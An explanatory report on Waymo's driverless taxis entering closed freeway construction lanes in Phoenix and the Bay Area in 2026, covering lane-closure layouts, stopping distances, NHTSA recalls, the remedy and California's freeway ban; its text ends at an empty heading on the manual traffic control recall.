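# Waymo's repeated failures at freeway construction zones in 2026

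## What must a driverless car do at a freeway construction zone?

In April and May 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, drove into freeway lanes and ramps that road crews had closed in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, and in November California barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Crews work on foot in these lanes, often separated from 65 mph traffic by little more than a row of cones, so a car that enters a closed lane at speed can easily kill someone.

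### Waymo's freeway service

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no person at the wheel to take over. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. In 2026 the company had the fifth and sixth generations on public roads, and a recall that spring over a flooded street covered both (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to the report Waymo filed in June about construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), only fifth-generation systems, 3,871 of them, could then drive on a freeway without a human driver.

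An ADS's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. In June 2026 that domain included freeways for Waymo's fifth-generation system but not for the sixth. A company can shrink the domain at any time, for example by pausing freeway trips. Excluding only construction zones is much harder, because a crew can set one up overnight.

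Waymo began offering public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area on 12 November 2025. Its cars had by then driven millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests, according to the company's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that no other US robotaxi company offered freeway rides without a driver or safety monitor in the car; Tesla kept a safety monitor in the driver's seat on its highway routes in Austin. Waymo told reporters that it used the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets, and had added closed-course and simulation testing for freeway conditions. The cars would travel at up to the speed limit. A car that needed to pull over would try to leave the freeway first and find a safe spot on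 a nearby road.

Until the November pause, riders could take freeway trips in five areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. News reports agree on those five but not on how many areas Waymo served in total. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15. The higher figure looks right. Quartz (2026) listed 11 areas in July, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave a total of 14 in September. Waymo also had riders in Las Vegas by 21 October, which would make 15. Waymo's fleet also grew quickly, from about 2,500 cars at the freeway launch to the 4,488 that Rivers (2026) reported a year later in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

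### The layout of a lane closure

In this report, a construction zone is a stretch of road, lane or ramp that a crew has closed or rearranged for road work. An incursion is a car's entry into the closed part, whether or not the car hits anything. US closures look broadly alike because the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes a national manual of signs and markings, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD). Part 6 of the manual, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), covers road work.

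When the right-hand lane of a freeway is closed ahead, a car in that lane first passes three warning signs. FHWA recommends placing the last sign 1,000 feet before the point where the lane starts to close, the second 1,500 feet before that, and the first another 2,640 feet back. The first sign is therefore 5,140 feet, or nearly a mile, before the closure. At 65 mph, the car covers that distance in about 54 seconds. In that time it has to identify which lane is closing, find a gap in the next lane and merge.

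Near the start of the closure there is usually an arrow board, a panel of lights that flash an arrow or chevrons towards the open lanes. Next, a slanting line of cones or drums, called the taper, moves traffic out of the closing lane. After the taper, the cones run straight along the edge of the closed lane. Behind them there may be an empty buffer that gives a stray vehicle room to recover. The people, trucks and materials are in the work space beyond it. At the far end, a downstream taper of 50 to 100 feet may reopen the lane, sometimes with an "End Road Work" sign.

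Traffic can pass freeway workers at close to its normal speed, since FHWA advises against cutting the speed limit by more than 10 mph unless the site requires it, reasoning that drivers slow down only when they see a need to. Crews do much of the work at night, when traffic is thinner and often faster. The work space can move along the road during a shift. If it moves continuously, crews can leave out the cones and rely on arrow boards and flashing lights mounted on trucks. On shorter jobs, the permanent lane lines often stay visible and may lead into the closed lane, so a driverless car has to follow the cones instead of the lines.

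To close a road, FHWA recommends a Type 3 barricade, which has three striped rails and stands at least five feet high and four feet wide. A crew closing a ramp may run barricades across its whole width, and may put an electronic message sign further back to give notice. At an entrance ramp, the car usually arrives from a city street at modest speed, and it has to recognise that its planned route is closed and find another. At a closed exit, the car is already moving at freeway speed and must continue to a later exit. The first incursions of 2026 began at ramps. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April.

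### Tapers, cones and the gaps between them

The length of a taper depends on the width of the closed lane and the speed of the traffic. Write L for the taper's length in feet, W for the sideways shift in feet and S for the speed in mph (the posted limit, or the speed at which traffic actually moves). FHWA's minimum for a merging taper is then:

- L = W × S, at 45 mph or more
- L = W × S² / 60, at 40 mph or less

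For a 12-foot lane, the formulas give 12 × 65 = 780 feet at 65 mph and 12 × 25² / 60 = 125 feet at 25 mph. The *California MUTCD 2014 Edition* used the same two formulas, and a City of San José table also gives 125 feet at 25 mph.

California is stricter than FHWA about cone spacing. FHWA recommends gaps in feet no greater than the speed limit in mph within a taper, and no greater than twice the speed limit along the closed lane. *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, keeps that rule at low speeds, but from 50 mph upwards it caps the gaps at 50 feet within a taper and 100 feet along the closed lane.

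| For a 12-foot lane | 65 mph | 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum taper length | 780 ft | 125 ft |
| Largest gap in the taper, FHWA | 65 ft | 25 ft |
| Largest gap in the taper, Caltrans | 50 ft | 25 ft |
| Largest gap along the closed lane, FHWA | 130 ft | 50 ft |
| Largest gap along the closed lane, Caltrans | 100 ft | 50 ft |

Both agencies issue these spacings as guidance, which ranks below a binding standard. Wind or passing trucks can also move cones after a crew places them. Caltrans has a tighter spacing of 25 feet at 65 mph for shorter jobs where lane markings are absent or conflict with the cones.

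A 100-foot gap between cones is more than six times the length of an ordinary car. A car about seven feet wide, including mirrors, takes up 7 / sin θ feet of the cone line when it crosses at an angle θ. It can therefore get through the gap without touching a cone at an angle of only about four degrees, which at 65 mph is a brisk lane change. In slow traffic beside a closure, a car can easily turn more steeply and needs a smaller gap. So a car in the open lane next to a closure can move into the closed lane almost as it would move into any other. Seven of Waymo's cars did this in the Bay Area in May.

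The taper slants across the lane so gradually that, at Caltrans' spacing, each cone stands only about nine inches further over than the last. A car that drove straight on would hit about nine cones. They might not stop it, because Caltrans and FHWA both require cones made of a material that won't damage a vehicle that hits them. Concrete barriers could stop a car, but FHWA advises against using them to form a merging taper except in low-speed urban areas. So on a freeway, a car stays out of a closed lane mostly because its driver understands what the cones mean.

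Cones must be at least 28 inches tall on freeways, and on any highway at night. On state highways, Caltrans requires their reflective bands to be visible at night from 1,000 feet under high-beam headlights to a person with normal eyesight. A car going 65 mph covers that distance in ten and a half seconds.

### Stopping distance

How early a car has to recognise a closure depends on how far it travels before it can stop. The standard formula is

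d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate of braking. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose an ADS needs half a second and then brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared. At 65 mph, or 29.1 metres per second, the car travels 14.5 metres during the delay and about 105.5 while braking, 120 metres in all. At 25 mph the two parts are 5.6 and 15.6 metres, or 21 in all. The speed is 2.6 times higher on the freeway and the stopping distance nearly six times longer, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

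The half-second reaction time and 4 m/s² braking rate are illustrative. An emergency stop on a dry road might reach 8 m/s², which would cut the freeway figure to about 67 metres. Human drivers need more room. FHWA uses stopping distances of 645 feet (197 metres) at 65 mph and 155 feet (47 metres) at 25 mph. The formula gives almost the same distances for a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3.4 m/s².

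The 120-metre stopping distance is about 394 feet, or half the length of the taper. A car that detects the closure at the first cone of the taper can still stop before the last one. A car that detects it only after driving between the cones further along will pass about four more before it stops, even if it reacts at once. If the crew has left no buffer, there may be people within that distance.

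A driverless car that stops in an open freeway lane because it is in doubt can cause the crash it was trying to avoid. On a 25 mph street, stopping is often reasonable and usually causes a delay and annoys some drivers. But suppose a driver is doing 65 mph on a freeway when a van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 100 metres away. By FHWA's assumptions, the driver covers 73 of those metres before starting to brake and, without room to swerve, hits the car at about 57 mph. Construction zones make this worse because the shoulder may be closed and the next lane may be full of merging traffic. Waymo's plan to leave the freeway before pulling over therefore makes sense, but it only works if the car can reach an exit.

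It is therefore safest for the car to recognise the closure while it still has time to merge. If it misses that chance, what it should do next depends on which side of the cones it is on. In the open lane, it should generally keep moving with the traffic, slowing if necessary. In the closed lane, continuing at speed is the worst option because there are people further down the lane. Slowing to a stop there keeps the car out of the path of freeway traffic, though a work truck may still come through. If the car can't tell whether its lane is closed, it has to weigh the risk of stopping in an open lane against the risk of continuing at speed in a closed one, while travelling 29 metres every second.

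### Remote assistance and recalls

Through remote assistance, a driverless Waymo car can request advice from staff, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round, but do not steer. If a person took five seconds to look and reply, a car at freeway speed would travel about 145 metres, more than its full stopping distance. The car must therefore nearly always make the first decision at a closure itself.

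A safety recall is the formal procedure in US law for dealing with a car whose design or software turns out to be unsafe. The manufacturer reports the safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and takes on a duty to correct it. The correction, called the remedy, is usually new software for an ADS rather than a repair at a garage. In its letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall, NHTSA (2026) listed the affected component as self-driving software. Waymo owns every affected car, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to supply. It could install the remedy on the whole fleet itself and choose whether to keep the cars in service or off the freeways.

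## What went wrong in spring 2026, and what did the June recall change?

Waymo's cars had trouble with traffic cones years before the company offered freeway rides. In May 2021 a passenger named Joel Johnson filmed a 41-minute trip in a driverless Waymo van in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and posted the video on YouTube. The van was trying to turn right onto a four-lane road but stopped because of cones in the right-hand lane, according to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*. It requested remote assistance, and a Waymo employee sent it guidance on changing its path. Waymo later admitted that the guidance was "improper" but wouldn't elaborate, according to ABC17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

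The van completed the turn and soon stopped again, partly blocking a lane. After four minutes it backed up slightly and blocked more of the road, so other drivers had to cross a double yellow line to get round it. A construction crew removed a cone from its path, but the van didn't move. A few minutes later, a Waymo employee was telling Johnson over the van's audio system that roadside help was on its way when the van drove off, and the employee asked, "Are we moving?" The van stopped at more cones further down the road, then drove a short distance away when the roadside worker walked up to it. The worker eventually took the wheel, and Johnson arrived about 20 minutes late.

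Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN he was surprised that nobody ordered the van to stay put until the roadside worker could take over. Waymo said that the van had operated safely throughout and that the company had since improved its procedures. The van had detected the cones but mostly hesitated, blocking a lane on a city street and delaying its passenger. The cars that entered freeway construction zones in 2026 instead kept going when they should have stayed out.

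### The incursions in Phoenix and the Bay Area

The earliest incursion in Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA happened on 11 April 2026, when one car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Some trade coverage got this number wrong. CBT News, for example, counted eight that day.

Waymo described all of the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned". Arizona's transport department, ADOT (2026), had published a list of closures for the weekend of 17 to 20 April. The list included northbound State Route 51 from Interstate 10 to Colter Street, closed from 9 p.m. on Friday, and a stretch of eastbound Loop 202 in Chandler, closed from 10 p.m. Both were due to reopen at 5 a.m. on Monday. Waymo didn't tell NHTSA which freeways its cars had entered, so these may not be the ones. If they were, the closures had been in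 place for more than a day when the cars arrived on Sunday, and anyone could have looked them up beforehand.

In the Bay Area, the cars entered a construction zone in a different way. On Monday 18 May, seven of them were driving next to a closed lane, where construction was under way, and went between the cones into it.

Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the seven, according to The Washington Times (2026). He and his fiancé were on Highway 101, about five minutes into a ride back to San Francisco, when they reached the construction zone. Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, reported Slade's account. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with officers shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo continued to the end of the zone, took an exit and drove into a residential neighbourhood, and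 the couple went home in an Uber.

SFist (2026) reported that Slade posted a video that week and wrote that the car had reached highway speed "through construction trucks". In a later television interview, quoted in Futurism's *Near Death Experience*, he said there were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance, when the car accelerated. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it closely matches what Waymo told NHTSA about how its cars entered construction zones and drove once inside.

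Twelve of the thirteen incursions happened on two days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. Waymo gave NHTSA no times or exact locations, so it is unclear whether the cars on each day entered the same construction zone, or whether staff had time to warn the others after the first one entered.

There may have been more than thirteen events. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events", but it did not describe the others. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) gives the number as "at least 13". Waymo's recall report mentions no crash or injury in any of them.

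### Two causes of the defect

Waymo gave NHTSA two reasons why a car might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might enter because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For the Phoenix incursions, Waymo cited only a failure to recognise the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area it gave both reasons, joined by "and/or", so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those seven cars had recognised that the lane was closed. Waymo also left blank the separate space on NHTSA's form for the cause of a defect.

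The second cause is harder to picture. Suppose a car is driving beside a closed lane when another vehicle starts to cut in front of it. The car can brake and stay in its lane, or it can move into the closed lane, which may look empty. Let p be the chance of a collision if it stays, and H the harm that collision would do. Let q be the chance of hitting a worker or a truck in the closed lane, and W the harm that would do. Moving over is the better choice only if

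qW < pH

Suppose staying has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor collision (H = 1), and moving over has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a worker, which is 100 times as bad (W = 100). The expected harm is 0.01 for staying and 0.5 for moving over, so the car should stay.

A car that fails to recognise the construction zone treats the closed lane as an ordinary empty one, with q close to zero. It calculates almost no expected harm from moving over, so even a slight hazard in its own lane is enough to send it through the cones. A car with the wrong priorities may estimate q correctly but give W too low a value. If it sets W at 1, the expected harm of moving over is 0.005, half that of staying, so it also enters the closed lane. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software makes such choices, but the example shows why correcting one cause would not correct the other.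 A car that recognises the closure may still enter if W is too low, and raising W does little if the car hasn't detected the closure.

Waymo could not forbid its cars to enter closed lanes in all cases, because if a truck is about to hit the car at 65 mph, moving into an empty closed lane and braking may be the safest response. That is presumably why Waymo wrote "inappropriately".

Slade's car sped up in the closed lane, whereas a car that had detected the closure and entered the lane to avoid a collision should have slowed down. The simplest explanation is that it had not recognised the construction zone and was treating the lane as open freeway. But Slade also told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which suggests that it was trying to avoid the traffic around it. Both causes may have contributed, but his account isn't enough to confirm this.

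### From the first restriction to the recall

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings on 20 April to respond to the incursions, nine days after the first one in Phoenix and one day after the next five. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Waymo did not tell NHTSA when it lifted these restrictions or whether they had applied outside Phoenix, but its cars were on Bay Area freeways on 18 May.

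The committee met again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incursions. This time it set a stricter condition, restricting freeway driving until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes.

Waymo confirmed the pause that Thursday. In a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, it said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume freeway routes soon. Its cars kept running on city streets. The company didn't cite a specific incident, so reporters pointed to Slade's video. Waymo later said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. But the full list of dates did not appear until NHTSA published the recall on 17 June, more than two months after the first Phoenix incursion.

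A second internal body, the Safety Board, had to decide whether to hold a recall. On 1 June it reviewed the matter and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. It reviewed that information on 8 June and decided on a recall. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA on 12 June, according to the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

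The recall covered all 3,871 systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Their production dates ranged from 17 March 2022 to 19 May 2026, the day of the second restriction.

Philip Koopman, a researcher in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo acted too late. He says a company that put safety first would have investigated on 11 April and been ready to stop freeway driving then, without waiting for more incidents. He considers the operational changes Waymo made after the Phoenix incursions a quick fix that failed in May. He sees the same pattern in Waymo's earlier problems with cars entering flooded roads and passing stopped school buses. In each case, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, had further incidents and eventually issued a recall.

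Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for illegally passing stopped school buses, but they illegally passed another one in January 2026. By March, the National Transportation Safety Board was investigating the January incident, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

Waymo did restrict freeway driving in April, and its cars made a slightly different mistake in May. Knowing that a ramp is closed would not necessarily stop a car from driving between cones further along the freeway. This difference mostly supports Koopman's criticism, because Waymo appears to have dealt with the kind of entry it had just seen, when the more general problem was that its cars could treat a closed lane as usable. By 19 May Waymo evidently held a similar view, since it kept the restrictions in place until it had found the root causes.

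Koopman also notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he says this doesn't prove the stories caused them. The evidence is mixed. The Field Safety Committee met within a day of the Bay Area incursions, apparently in response to the incursions themselves. But Waymo didn't decide to issue a recall until nearly three weeks later, when Slade's ride was already well known, and it had known about six incursions since April without issuing one.

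### The remedy

Waymo gave few details of the remedy in its first public recall report. It promised software that would help the cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". In its letter of 17 June, NHTSA described the remedy as still under development, with freeway driving restricted in the meantime, but Waymo had started installing the new software the day before.

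Waymo gave a fuller description in an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July, which left the defect, the number of systems and the chronology unchanged. In June, the company had written that newly produced vehicles would operate under its "latest scope of operation", which at that point meant staying off the freeways. In July, it wrote instead that they would receive the latest software, so it was now relying on the remedy rather than on keeping the cars off freeways.

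Some of the changes were meant to stop cars from entering construction zones at all:

- **Planned closures.** Waymo made operational changes to "better identify and mitigate potential entry" into construction zones that road agencies had planned in advance. It did not explain how. The obvious method is to collect closure notices and send cars another way, which could have prevented the Phoenix incursions. It would do less about a closure that starts early or that nobody has announced. Waymo had also made changes to improve its awareness of closures after the Phoenix incursions, so this was its second attempt at much the same thing.

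- **Recognition.** The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones. This addressed the cause that Waymo gave for Phoenix and one of the two it gave for the Bay Area. Waymo did not say whether the improvement concerned cones, signs or something else, or how often the cars still missed a closure. Several things make closures hard to recognise, and a general improvement could easily leave some of them untouched.

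- **Priorities.** The software now gave construction zones more weight against other freeway hazards. In the formula above, this amounts to raising W. It should stop a car from moving into a closed lane to avoid a minor problem, provided that the car has recognised the closure. If Waymo set the weight too high, a car might stay in its lane and accept a serious collision when there was an empty lane beside it.

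The remaining changes applied to cars that had already entered a construction zone. Waymo was right to include them, because its recognition software would still miss some closures.

The first was a reduction in speed whenever a car detected that it "may be" in a construction zone, so the car doesn't have to be certain before it slows down. Waymo did not give the new speed, but even a moderate reduction would make stopping distances much shorter. A car that needs 120 metres to stop from 65 mph needs only 38 metres from 35 mph. Workers would also have more time to get out of the way. The drawback is that a car may mistake something else for a construction zone and slow down on an open freeway, where the driver behind may not expect it. Waymo therefore had to decide how much evidence a car needs before it slows, but it did not disclose that threshold.

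The new software also improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it may be in a construction zone. Waymo's usual rule is that a car should try to leave the freeway before pulling over. That can be the wrong rule in a closed lane, because the car may have to pass the whole work crew to reach an exit. Slade's car left at an exit with the highway patrol behind it, and may have been following this rule. Waymo did not say what its cars would now do instead.

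Finally, Waymo made "more Remote Assistance capability" available once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. Staff could perhaps confirm that the lane was closed and advise the car on how to leave. The lower speed makes this more practical, because in five seconds a car covers about 78 metres at 35 mph and 145 metres at 65 mph. But the 2021 ride in Chandler showed that remote staff can give bad advice and that a car may drive off while they are still deciding what to do. Waymo did not say whether remote staff could now order a car to stop and stay stopped, as Smith had expected them to do in Chandler.

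All of these changes are reasonable responses to what happened in April and May, but it is hard to judge how well they worked because Waymo's amended report contains no test results.

### The return to the freeways

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before it finished the installations, though it may have sent only updated cars. It had kept its cars off the freeways for 37 days after the second restriction, but began returning them only nine days after the first installations.

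The public had to wait longer for freeway rides. Waymo announced on 29 July that it was bringing them back, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Riders had to register their interest in the app and wait for approval. Waymo said it might still send a car by another route for reasons it knew about in advance, such as heavy traffic. It did not explain what its cars had been doing on freeways in the five weeks before the announcement. A gradual return would have let Waymo check the remedy on real roads with fewer passengers at risk.

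Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", in a statement that Gizmodo quoted from TechCrunch. The company had decided that its cars were ready to drive past construction zones again, so it did not limit their return to routes with no closures nearby.

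## What happened on the freeways in October and November 2026?

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in October, about nine weeks after the company started bringing back public freeway rides. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways "in the coming days", so riders there had probably had freeway trips for about two months by 1 October, the start of Waymo's list of autumn incursions.

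Waymo counted 11 incursions in the 40 days to 9 November, close to the spring's pace of 13 in 38 days. A comparison per mile might look quite different, but Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage for either period. The table lists the events by date, along with a confrontation with police on Interstate 280 that Waymo may or may not have counted.

| Date | Cars | Place | What happened | How it ended |
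|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | 5 (4 if the count includes Interstate 280) | Unknown | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No collision or injury |
| 5 November | 3 | Route 101 near Burlingame | Cars entered an active closure | No collision or injury |
| 6 November | 1 | Interstate 280 northbound, near John Daly Boulevard | Car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | Officers blocked the car and it rejoined the queue |
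| 9 November | 3 | Unknown | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | No collision or injury |

Much less is publicly known about these incidents than about those in the spring. No passenger has publicly given an account like Slade's, and it is unclear whether any of these cars had passengers. One of the June changes was supposed to slow a car down when it might be inside a construction zone, but Waymo has not published the cars' speeds, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they slowed down.

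### The first eight incursions

Waymo reported the first eight incursions, from 1 October to 6 November, in its November recall report to NHTSA. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that they involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. If Wilkins is right, Waymo had extended driverless freeway driving to the sixth generation since June. The sixth-generation cars were not part of the June recall, though Waymo may well have given them the same software.

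Only three of the eight have a published date and place. On Thursday 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, a few miles south of San Francisco. Potter reported this finding by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. Slade's car had driven through the cones on the same freeway in May. "Active" suggests that work was under way, and a DMV spokesman whom Rivers quoted spoke of construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment in them. The DMV's published account leaves out whether the crew had closed a lane or a ramp, what time it was and how the cars got out.

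Reports differ on whether the three cars entered together. Potter described one closure on one date. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a register that draws on press reports, has them entering construction zones near Burlingame "on separate occasions". The most likely reading is that the cars reached the same closure minutes or hours apart, which would make both accounts true, but the interval is unknown. An hour's gap would have given Waymo time to reroute the other two cars after the first incursion, whereas cars arriving within seconds of each other probably made the same mistake before anyone could step in.

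### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The next day, a Waymo car came to a closure that had no cones. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, at the southern edge of San Francisco, to clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars enter the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass. This empties the road ahead, so people can work on it for a few minutes without setting up a taper.

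As an illustration, suppose the debris is two miles ahead and the patrol cars slow the traffic behind them to 20 mph. The patrol cars take six minutes to reach the debris, while the last of the traffic ahead of them, at 65 mph, passes it in just under two. This gives a crew about four minutes on an empty road. If a car slips past the patrol cars halfway along and speeds up to 65 mph, it covers the remaining mile in 55 seconds and reaches the crew about two minutes before they expect any traffic. Officers can also stop traffic completely, as they did on Interstate 280.

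Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the Waymo approaching the stopped line of cars near John Daly Boulevard and trying to get round it. A video filmed from the front row of traffic shows the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and then pausing. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. The Highway Patrol confirmed this sequence to local media, and the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.

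Other accounts describe more aggressive driving. Rivers wrote that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter wrote in his later article on the ban that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, wrote that it "tried to blow right by". In all the accounts, the car tried to get past and the police stopped it. They differ mainly on how fast and how aggressively it drove, and the version in which it hesitated is the most detailed. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that nobody was hurt.

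Reports also differ on the date. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, wrote on 11 November that the incident had happened on Tuesday, which would be the 10th. Potter gave Friday 6 November in both of his articles. In the second, which listed the incidents behind the DMV's decision, he placed it the day after the Burlingame incursions. The 6th is more likely, and Tuesday may be when the video began to spread.

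Hogan found traffic breaks confusing when he first moved to California, but when he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind them. He argues that driving is partly social, and that drivers handle improvised rules by working out what other people on the road want. An ADS may have no rule for a patrol car that zigzags across an open freeway. He also points out that little holds the traffic back, as he has seen a single patrol car control six lanes.

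Hogan doubts that the car would have done much damage if it had got through, because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. He may be right about most such cases, since a car with a clear view of people on an empty road has a good chance of stopping in time. But the crew would be relying entirely on the car, with no cones, buffer or parked truck to protect them.

It is unclear whether this car is one of Waymo's eight. The count ends on 6 November, the day of the traffic break, and Rivers discusses the event as background to the closed-lane recall. But police had stopped traffic in every lane, which is different from a crew closing one lane for construction.

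### The software update and the incursions of 9 November

Waymo also changed its software on 6 November. Wilkins quoted Waymo as telling NHTSA that the update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Exposure here is how often a car meets a closure. Sending cars around known closures reduces their exposure and therefore the expected number of incursions, but a car that still meets a closure is as likely to drive into it as before.

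On Monday 9 November, three days after the update, three more cars entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction and marked with cones. These cars are separate from the three at Burlingame. The dates are four days apart, and Waymo counted the 9 November cars separately from the first eight.

The update did not keep the fleet out of closed lanes, and Waymo had left its cars on the freeways while relying on it. Koopman had already criticised the company for relying on quick fixes in this way. The three new incursions do not prove that the update was useless, however. Waymo may not have installed it on those cars yet, and if all three met the same closure, one unusual layout could have caused all the incursions.

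Knowing where the 9 November incursions happened would help to explain California's response. The DMV acted two days later but cited the incidents at Burlingame and on Interstate 280 rather than those of 9 November. The last three cars may have been in another state, or the DMV may have already decided to act when it heard about them.

### California's restriction and the nationwide pause

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off California freeways. The public learned of the restriction on Tuesday 17 November.

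In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area. In November, it responded to the Burlingame incursions with a software update and kept driving until a regulator stopped it six days after the incursions. Waymo had more reason for caution the second time, because it had already recalled its cars for much the same behaviour and told NHTSA that it had a remedy.

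The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This nationwide pause must have begun by the evening of Tuesday 17 November, when Aguilar Prieto reported it, although Hogan dated it to Wednesday. None of the reports mentions an earlier pause outside California, so Waymo's cars there may have kept using freeways for most of a week after California had found them too dangerous for freeways.

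Waymo said that the incident on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The first statement is consistent with the rest of the record, and nobody has reported a crash in any of the eleven incursions. The second is harder to agree with, because at least six of the eleven cars entered closed lanes on two days less than a week apart, and the DMV described the incursions as recurrent. Waymo may mean that its cars pass many closures without trouble, which could well be true, but the company would have to publish the number of closures passed to show it.

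The company also said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. Its driverless cars continued to run on surface streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist can take over when a car heads for the cones, so Waymo can still learn how its software handles real closures with much less risk to road workers.

### The closed-lane recall

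Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on Thursday 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Recall 26E086 concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement to Gizmodo that Wilkins quoted.

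Wilkins described the closed-lane defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" a closed lane. He credited these words to the DMV but linked them to Waymo's report to NHTSA, so they are probably Waymo's own. "Improperly recognizing" resembles one of the causes Waymo gave in June, a failure to recognise the construction zone. The other June cause, putting too much weight on other hazards, could explain why a car entered a closed lane, but "failing to avoid" only describes what the car did.

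Waymo also said that in "unusual circumstances" a car might enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. Lane closures are common on freeways, so the company presumably meant something particular about these closures or the traffic around them, but it did not explain what. A car that keeps driving towards the crew is much more dangerous than one that stops as soon as it enters the closed lane.

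The recall almost certainly covers 4,488 cars, the figure Rivers gave. Rivers said that this appeared to be the whole driverless fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At least one other report, which The Machine Record lists, gave 3,871, but its writer had probably confused the new recall with the one in June. NHTSA's documents give exactly 3,871 for the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, and the report's headline linked the new recalls to incidents in Phoenix, where the April incursions took place. The difference of 617 isn't necessarily the number of sixth-generation cars, because Waymo may also have added or retired fifth-generation ones since June.

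When Waymo filed the recall, it was still working on a remedy. In the meantime it kept its driverless cars off freeways, much as it had in early June. This restriction keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes while it is in force, but it shrinks their operational design domain and doesn't fix the defect.

### The recall over manual traffic control

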